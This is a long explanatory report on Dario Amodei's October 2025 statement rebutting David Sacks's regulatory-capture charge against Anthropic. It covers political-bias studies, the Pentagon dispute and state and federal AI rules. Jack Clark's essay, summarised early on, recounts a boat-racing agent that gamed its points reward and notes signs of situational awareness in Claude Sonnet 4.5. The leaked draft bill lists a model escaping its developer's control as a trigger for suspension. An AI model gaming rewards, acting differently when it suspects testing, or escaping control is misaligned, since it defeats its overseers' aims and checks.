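# Dario Amodei's October 2025 statement answering the charge that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture

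## What was Anthropic accused of in October 2025, and by whom?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with colleagues who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 21 October 2025 he published a statement on the company's website defending its record on AI policy and its dealings with President Donald Trump's administration. He was answering a week of public criticism, most of it from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation that suited it. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic and heads its policy work.

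### Regulatory capture and preemption

Sacks's main accusation, regulatory capture, is a concept from economics. It occurs when a regulated industry or firm shapes rules to serve itself, often by burdening its rivals. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. His *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) challenged the assumption that governments regulate to protect the public, arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them. Industries may want subsidies or fixed prices, but Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who can enter its market as well. A licence that costs an established firm little can keep a newcomer out. On this theory, a firm that asks for regulation deserves some suspicion, but only the content of the rule and whom it burdens can show whether that suspicion is justified.

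Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. Gizmodo took him to mean that Anthropic cynically presents itself as the company in favour of regulation so that it can push policies that help it and stifle new competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks repeated the capture charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post.

Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can replace state laws with a national rule, or it can forbid the states to act and set no rule of its own. The moratorium, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate removed from Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill in July 2025, would have done the second.

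### The political setting

The administration wanted few rules for AI and, above all, did not want each state to set its own. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), the White House backed the moratorium, arguing that fifty different sets of state rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Sacks tied this to competition with China, which he described as the only other country with the talent and resources to beat the United States.

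Suspicion of companies that asked for regulation also predated the October dispute. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that when a large incumbent requests safety rules, officials should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* connects Vance's remarks with a belief, then common among Trump officials, that people were greatly overstating what AI could do.

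Anthropic had opposed the administration on two policies, the moratorium and chip exports. Amodei called the moratorium "too blunt", and after it failed the company endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law at the end of September, about two weeks before the quarrel began. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei had also criticised the administration's handling of export restrictions on advanced AI chips and wanted tighter controls on sales to China.

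Amodei had also publicly supported Kamala Harris for president in 2024 and likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reports that he was absent from a dinner Trump gave for technology executives in early September 2025. It also relays a report that Anthropic had turned down requests from federal law enforcement to use its AI for purposes including domestic surveillance. The headline of Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* suggests how some Washington reporters already saw the company in May.

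### Clark's essay

On 13 October 2025 Clark used his AI research newsletter, Import AI, to publish a talk he had given at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark writes, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He adds that some people are spending a lot of money to persuade the public otherwise.

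Clark has watched AI systems gain new abilities for over a decade as developers used more computing power, and he sees no technical obstacle ahead. He says developers grow these systems more than they design them, so they do not fully understand the result. He points to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. The company's tests had found a jump in signs of "situational awareness", meaning the model sometimes acted as if it knew it was an AI tool. Clark says in a preamble that his case does not depend on whether such a system is conscious. He is frightened because something is happening inside it that nobody can fully explain or predict.

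Clark's example of AI going wrong dates from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a barrel that gave a high score, and instead of finishing the race it steered the boat in circles, repeatedly hitting the barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire. It had pursued points, which were only a stand-in for what the researchers wanted. Clark thinks a language model trained on some rough measure of helpfulness has the same problem. He also worries that AI tools now write some of the code used to build their successors. He says this is not yet self-improving AI, but he cannot rule out that a later system will want a say in its own design.

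Clark describes himself in the essay as "deeply afraid" and also as an optimist about making AI work for people. His requests are mild by comparison. He wants AI companies to spend less time pressing their own theories of disaster and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He urges people anxious about jobs to force the companies to share economic data. He says those worried about mental health or children should force them to monitor their platforms for harm and publish what they find, and those worried about misaligned systems (AI whose goals depart from what people want) should force them to disclose details. He does not propose a licence or a pause, and he names no state bill.

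One passage could still arouse suspicion. Clark expects a crisis, and he observes that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". In context, he is arguing for having transparency rules in place before the crisis comes, but a reader who already believed that Anthropic was stoking fear to get laws passed could easily take the remark as evidence of that.

### The exchange, 14 to 20 October

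Sacks replied on X on Tuesday 14 October that Anthropic "is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) reported the post for Bloomberg the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and took a slightly different view in some. He said the company had backed SB 53 because Congress had made no progress and tends to be slow with large packages of legislation, but that a single federal standard would be better. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*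 also quotes him asking whether Sacks had published any approach to the federal regulation that Sacks said was needed.

Clark's reply on X was more conciliatory. The blogger thezvi quotes it at length in *AI #138 Part 2*, a commentary very hostile to Sacks. Clark wrote that Anthropic had over 300,000 business customers, including many startups, and had learned from working with startups that simple rules would help everyone if a threshold exempted small firms. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft. He argued that adopting such rules early would make a harsh reaction later less likely, and cited the nuclear industry as a case where one occurred. He ended by offering to work with Sacks's team.

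The offer did not calm the dispute. On 15 October, Bloomberg ran a column whose headline attributed the feud to Anthropic's principles instead. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) presented Sacks's post as an escalation of frustration that had been building for months. Sacks denied that the administration was targeting the company, and noted that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025), he said instead that it was Anthropic's strategy "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration".

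Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, also criticised AI safety organisations more broadly that week. He wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex", long allied with the left and angry at losing influence, was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. He linked it to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors have funded much AI safety research. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Krishnan asked how many employees of safety organisations put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 per cent, why so much of the money for forecasting AI progress came from one circle of funders, and how often these organisations talked to people who use or sell AI in ordinary life. He also imagined someone in 1997 deciding that Google's search algorithm threatened mankind, and stopping it.

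Krishnan's complaint is not entirely consistent with Sacks's. Accusing a company of capture means claiming that it exaggerates because it profits, whereas Krishnan described people driven by ideology, who presumably mean what they say. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took a view closer to Krishnan's, judging that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagree about the technology. People can be sincere and still profit, but evidence for one motive is not evidence for the other.

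Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a large donor to the Democratic Party, defended Anthropic on Monday 20 October. He called the company "one of the good guys" and listed it with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as firms trying to deploy AI responsibly. He wrote that other labs had put out "bots that sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent reference to Elon Musk's xAI. Hoffman was hardly neutral, since he is a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, which he disclosed had invested in Anthropic, but Newsio (2025) notes that he also held shares in its larger rival, OpenAI.

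Sacks answered that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Musk added one word of agreement. Hoffman replied that Sacks had not read the post. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Sacks restating his case in the same exchange. He said the "real issue" was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states" (states governed by Democrats), rather than research.

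### Four separate charges

By that Monday evening Sacks had run together several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

The charge that Anthropic exaggerates risk for gain is true only if its warnings go beyond what its leaders believe or the evidence supports, and the company expects a commercial return from them. Clark's essay shows how strongly he expresses himself, but it is little evidence of either. People outside the White House shared the suspicion. 404 Media, which is critical of Sacks, observed that many of the industry's critics also regard such talk as self-serving because it makes the companies seem more powerful and valuable.

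Sacks's charge that Anthropic is "principally responsible" for state AI regulation is a strong causal claim about bills in many states. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 and opposed the moratorium, which would have blocked all such laws, but neither position makes it the main source of the other bills. thezvi maintains that Anthropic had nothing to do with the origin of the state bills and would oppose most of them. He adds that Sacks had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a possible model for a national law.

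**Harming startups.** This accusation comes closest to Stigler's theory, since the firms harmed would be those trying to enter the market. Its strength depends on which companies the rules cover and what compliance costs them. Clark's figure of 300,000 business customers doesn't answer it, because a startup that builds its product on Claude is a customer, not a competitor. His proposed threshold does address it. SB 53 also has a threshold, and requires only AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety protocols.

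**Building politically biased models.** The administration used "woke" to mean a left-leaning slant, and in July 2025 Trump had ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". Researchers can measure whether Claude's answers lean left without knowing anything about Anthropic's lobbying. The charge's connection to state regulation is less clear, because SB 53, which 404 Media takes to be one of Sacks's targets, concerns safety disclosures and has no rule about the political content of a model's output. The charge is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's defence of the previous week, when he cited the approval of Claude for government use as proof that the White House was treating Anthropic fairly.

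## What does the statement say, and are its claims about government work, China and political bias accurate?

Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published on 21 October, was much friendlier than the quarrel that prompted it. He opened by agreeing with Vice President Vance, who had recently said that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that the aim should be to maximize the good and minimize the bad. Amodei called this position wise and popular. He wrote that handling AI's effects on society "should be a matter of policy over politics" and that he believed Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing. He said that inaccurate claims about the company had recently increased and now needed correcting.

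In the three sections that follow, Amodei lists areas of agreement with the Trump administration, explains why Anthropic prefers a national AI standard but supported SB 53 in the meantime, and defends Claude against the charge of political bias. He closes by describing Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit, and by quoting Vance again.

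Amodei never names Sacks, Clark or Clark's essay, and he never uses the words "regulatory capture", "fear-mongering" or "woke". He attributes the criticism only to "some" people, or to arguments he has heard. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* linked the statement to Sacks's post of 14 October.

Amodei directly answers two of Sacks's four charges. On startups, he says that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of them, so harming them would make no sense. Clark had made much the same argument on X, and both replies leave a gap because these startups are Anthropic's customers, not its competitors. Amodei also points to the revenue threshold in SB 53. On bias, he cites data. On the charge that Anthropic was behind state regulation across the country, he explains the company's support for one Californian bill but does not discuss the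 others. He does not directly answer the accusation that started the quarrel, that Anthropic frightens people for gain. At most, he says that the company speaks honestly about risks and will refuse to build some products even if they would make money. That gives someone who already doubted Anthropic's good faith no reason to be persuaded.

### Revenue, federal work and hiring

Amodei writes that Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, making the company the fastest-growing software company in history. A run rate scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year, so Anthropic had not earned $7 billion in any twelve months. The figures come from Anthropic, which was privately held and published no accounts to check them against. Amodei doesn't compare Anthropic's growth with that of other software companies to support his claim.

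The defence contract is real, but $200 million is the most the government may spend under it, and the government has not promised any particular sum. Amodei describes a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. When Anthropic announced the award in July, it described an agreement "with a $200 million ceiling", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), also called the figure a ceiling. According to the contract database HigherGov, the department committed $1,999,998 at the time of the award, or 1 per cent of the ceiling. The Pentagon announced awards with the same ceiling to Google, OpenAI and xAI on the same day as Anthropic's.

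Anthropic's July announcement also supports what Amodei says about the government's existing use of Claude. It describes Claude running on classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and a plan to give more than 10,000 staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory access. Amodei adds that Anthropic offered Claude across the federal government for $1 through the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. Because the price is nominal, the offer is better evidence that Anthropic wanted federal users than that it had a large federal business, and it shows little about policy, which was the subject of the dispute.

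Amodei says Anthropic has hired both Republicans and Democrats and has senior former Trump officials on an advisory council, but he gives no names or numbers. The hiring claim would be true even if very few of the staff were Republicans, so it is weak evidence against the view that the company leans towards one party.

He is right that Anthropic publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan, the strategy the White House released in July 2025. Anthropic applauded the plan's promise of faster permits for data centres and energy projects, and its proposals to increase federal use of AI. It called the plan's emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent". But it wanted the plan to do more to make developers report their safety tests, and it repeated its opposition to blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act. It objected most sharply to the administration's recent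 decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China, which it said would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance".

Amodei leaves that objection out of his account of the company's alignment with the administration. The only disagreement he mentions there is with the moratorium, "a single proposed amendment" to the One Big Beautiful Bill. This is accurate about the bill, but a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic and the White House had disagreed about only one thing. He discusses chips later, but presents his view as agreement with two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, and does not mention that the administration had taken the other side.

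### Sales to Chinese-controlled companies

Amodei argues that filling Chinese data centres with American chips threatens the US lead more than a state law covering only the largest companies does. To show that Anthropic itself accepts costs, he says it is the "only frontier AI company" to restrict sales of AI services to companies under Chinese control.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, explained the rule to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He said the company prohibits access from certain regions, including China, and in September had extended the ban to firms anywhere that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in those regions. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer buy Claude.

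The accuracy of "only" therefore depends on whether restrictions are judged by a customer's location or its ownership. A rival that blocks users in China but serves Chinese-owned firms elsewhere also restricts Chinese customers, in the ordinary sense. Anthropic claims that no other frontier company had restricted customers based on ownership. That may well be true, but Amodei and Chhabra both speak for Anthropic, and neither described what competitors' rules allowed.

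Amodei wrote in October that the policy of keeping Chinese-owned firms away from Claude cost "significant short-term revenue". In February 2026 he put the loss at several hundred million dollars, without saying over what period. Against a run rate of $7 billion, that loss is noticeable but bearable. The policy also has some commercial value to Anthropic. Chhabra told the senators that Chinese labs were copying American models through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The policy should make that harder, which protects Anthropic's product as well as the country's lead.

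### Political bias

Amodei says the data contradict a claim that Anthropic's models are "uniquely politically biased". This charge is easier to answer than the one Sacks had made, about an "agenda" to bring in "Woke AI" through state regulation, because Amodei only has to show that other companies' models are at least as biased. He says that no model from any provider is fully balanced in every reply. He does not claim that Claude is free of bias, though Nextgov reported him as saying that it had no detectable bias.

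Amodei's first piece of evidence comes from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) ranked 20 chat models using four methods. He had the models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then counted phrases typical of each party in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "southern border" for Republicans. He used a small OpenAI model to label the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and to judge how favourably each model wrote about 290 public figures. He also gave each model three political quizzes ten times, then put the four results on a common scale and averaged them.

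Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model Amodei cites, ranked sixth least biased. Anthropic's other two entries, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, ranked eighth and 13th. Amodei says Sonnet was less biased than models from "most of the other major providers", and whether that is right depends on which models one compares. Five of the seven other developers had a model ahead of Sonnet, but four of those five models were small ones that anyone could download, not their makers' leading products. Among the larger models, only xAI's Grok was ahead of Sonnet. Meta's Llama 3 70B came 14th, OpenAI's GPT-4o 17th and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 19th. Amodei's claim holds for the larger models, which seem the fairer comparison.

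Amodei leaves out Rozado's main conclusion, that most of these systems lean left. Even the six least biased models had "a moderate left-leaning tilt". Rozado also warned that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking. The result was also old by October, when Anthropic's newest models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

The Stanford study measured users' perceptions of bias. Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Participants compared answers in pairs and judged whether either was biased and in which direction. The researchers collected 180,126 of these judgments, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

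On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and this was true of Democrats as well as Republicans. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and xAI's second, while Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, put Anthropic's models "somewhere in the middle" and said they leaned left, but her middle group also included xAI and DeepSeek, so it covers most of the range.

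Amodei concluded from the study that there was "no reason to single out Anthropic". The rankings support this, because participants rated at least two large competitors as more slanted. But they do not show that Anthropic had met the standard of neutrality in Trump's order, since a middling position in a field that leans left is not neutral.

Amodei also cited Anthropic's own test results for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as evidence of rapid progress. Three weeks later the company published a larger evaluation, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. The two requests in each pair took opposite political sides, for example one favouring Democratic healthcare policy and the other Republican. A model scored well if it answered both with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Fortune (2025) reported the evaluation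 in the context of the administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI".

The results call for caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, including of its own answers, and because the models were set up differently. The Claude models ran with their usual standing instructions, which Anthropic had recently updated to ask for even-handedness, while OpenAI's and Google's models ran with none. Anthropic disclosed both facts. To check the grading, it had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two sets of grades agreed 92 per cent of the time. Hall still objected, arguing in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies should not grade themselves. He and his colleagues had found that AI ratings of political slant often differ from those of Americans. In their own rerun in late summer 2025, people rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok as the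 most left-leaning.

The Washington Post ran an independent test in June 2026, reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The Post gave chatbots the questions from the Stanford study, asked for answers of no more than 30 words, and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table compares the Post's figures with Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the Post's figures by model.

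| Developer | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1), 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | not tested |
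| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |

Both tests rank the four developers they share in the same order, which is some reassurance that Anthropic did not tilt its test in its own favour. But Claude trails Gemini by only two or three points in Anthropic's test and by 36 in the Post's. A likely reason is that Anthropic tested whether Claude helps each side equally well when a user asks for that side's case, while the Post tested which views it expresses when a user asks an open question. A model could write equally good speeches for both parties and still lean one way when asked what the government should do.

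Anthropic objected that the Post's test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. The objection is fair, because 30 words leave little space for two sides of an argument, but Gemini gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers under the same limit. The scoring is also open to dispute. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour when the question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and failing to argue for conquest is weak evidence of a left-wing slant.

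Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave two political quizzes to several chatbots, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini repeatedly refused to answer. Refusing keeps a model from getting a partisan score, but the model could still have a political lean.

### The break with the Department of War

The alignment Amodei described ended within about four months. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote on 26 February that officials had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to force it to drop the limits using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. He called the threats contradictory,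 since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. Within two days, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also applied the label, which bars military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*.

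None of this makes the October statement false, since the contract and the deployments existed. But Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included the two disputed uses. The basis for the disagreement was therefore already present in the agreement he had cited as evidence of common ground.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The vote was two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds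 to treat continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further challenge.

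## What position did it take on state and federal AI rules, and did Anthropic keep to it?

In the October statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei argued that a uniform federal approach is better than a patchwork of state laws, but that AI moves too fast to wait for Congress. He therefore considered a carefully designed state law acceptable in the meantime if it covered only the largest developers. He called the federal preference "longstanding" and said he had proposed a national standard months before. Anthropic's position on who should regulate AI is easier to check than its professed goodwill towards the administration, because lobbying leaves letters and drafts behind.

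Amodei did not say how strong a federal law would have to be before it replaced state laws, or whether states could go beyond it. His word "uniform" suggests they could not, since states that add their own requirements recreate the patchwork of state laws. Both questions caused Anthropic trouble in 2026.

### The record before October 2025

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Early versions also created a new state office and let the attorney general sue before any harm occurred. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, removed the office and the lawsuits before harm, and relied more on holding developers liable after a disaster. Wiener accepted many of the changes. In August Amodei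 wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it the next month.

Amodei gave his account in a post on X in December 2026. A full Chinese translation appears in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), from the technology desk of the news site Phoenix. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, sketched alternative structures for it, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments and later telephoned the governor. He had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and Anthropic was not yet large. He thinks many of the safety advocates who attacked the company over its amendments did not understand this. No one can test whether he was right about 2024, but his account fits the letters. Anthropic asked for a weaker bill, got much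 of what it asked for, and then gave the bill lukewarm support.

The preference for federal rules is clearer in 2025. On 5 June Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times* and proposed a national transparency standard instead, which would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for serious dangers. States could pass their own laws in the meantime if they limited them to transparency, and the federal standard could later supersede those laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, as the October statement says. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

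Six days later Anthropic published a fuller transparency proposal that exempted smaller companies. It suggested example thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Amodei could therefore fairly say in October that Anthropic had proposed "an early version" of SB 53's exemption, though Anthropic's proposal would have applied to more companies. Its revenue threshold was a fifth of the one California adopted, and its spending test would have included a lab that spent heavily but had almost no revenue.

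### Whom SB 53 covers

Amodei wrote that SB 53 "is written to exempt any company" with annual gross revenue below $500 million, but the exemption in the law's text is narrower.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law requires more of large developers, which must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report to California's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

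Other duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Each must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. Amodei's claim that smaller companies are exempt is correct for the duty to publish safety protocols, which was the part he described, but not for the law as a whole.

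The error matters less in practice than it might seem, because few companies can afford 10²⁶ operations without large revenues, and those that can are heavily funded laboratories, not what most people mean by a startup. The law's fines for breaking the publication and reporting rules, up to $1 million a violation, apply only to large developers. SB 53 also fits Amodei's description of it as a stopgap, because the state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

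### More state laws

Congress passed no federal AI standard in the months after the statement, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money, and called for a legislative proposal that would preempt many of the laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states kept legislating.

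Anthropic also continued to support state AI laws. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the company helped to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which he describes as transparency legislation. In his December post, as translated by 凤凰网科技, he calls the Illinois law the strongest in the country and says he thinks Anthropic played a key part in its passage. He says there that the company also pushed for something stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic broke with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts bill requiring independent evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk every four months.

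That makes eight states. In October 2025 Amodei had defended "a single state law that only applies to the largest companies", but a year later Anthropic was helping to create something close to the patchwork he had said he didn't want. The rules differ even on incident reports, for which New York will allow 72 hours and California normally allows 15 days. Congress had still not acted, so the argument that it was too slow still held, but that argument was now needed to justify much more than one narrow bill. Sacks's complaint about Anthropic and state regulation also has more evidence behind it than when he made it.

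The patchwork of state AI laws may be milder than the number of states suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had gained little support, and that those that became law were more modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

### The Advanced AI Framework

By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He wanted regulation modelled on aviation, with compulsory testing of frontier models and a government power to block dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) turned this into the Advanced AI Framework. Its threshold for training a model is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's. The framework would cover companies that train models above that threshold and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development, a spending test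 revived from July 2025.

The framework also answered the first question that the October statement had left open. It proposed that Congress not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, federal law should override only state rules on the specific functions it takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and courts should resolve doubts in the states' favour. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, calls this approach "surgical".

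This was more than Anthropic had asked for a year earlier, when Amodei was ready to let a transparency standard supersede state laws. The change is defensible if the risks had grown as much as he said. Still, a federal law that would have satisfied Anthropic in October 2025 would not have been enough, in its view, to justify preemption eight months later.

The framework was less definite about blocking models. It listed options, including letting an agency issue orders directly or requiring it to go to court first, and left lawmakers to combine them.

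### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a confidential draft bill. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes an unfinished 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and penalty amounts still in brackets. The document does not name Anthropic, but a company spokesperson confirmed the draft. The table compares it with SB 53 and the framework.

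| | SB 53 | Advanced AI Framework | Leaked draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Size test | $500 million revenue, for the heavier duties | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | $500 million revenue |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Regular, by a qualified evaluator; licensing suggested | Every 180 days, by evaluators who certify themselves |
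| Stopping a model | No such power | By agency order or through a court | Only through a federal court, at first for 45 days |
| Effect on state AI laws | None | Narrow preemption, if the federal law is strong enough | Preempts rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

The test for stopping a model was narrow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

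Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found that the two bills largely agreed on preemption. Both would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 but leave in place laws on matters such as child safety. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

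The court procedure drew the angriest response. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to obtain than it already was. His prediction is difficult to assess because existing law has no procedure designed for such orders, but the one-sided instruction to judges is hard to defend, however large or small one thinks the risk is.

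Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, objected to the evaluators because he expected that, without licensing or standards, they would compete for the laboratories' business by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic had itself warned against "evaluator shopping" in its framework and suggested ways to prevent it. Hashim added that the draft never allowed Commerce to set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules once state laws were gone. He thought the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

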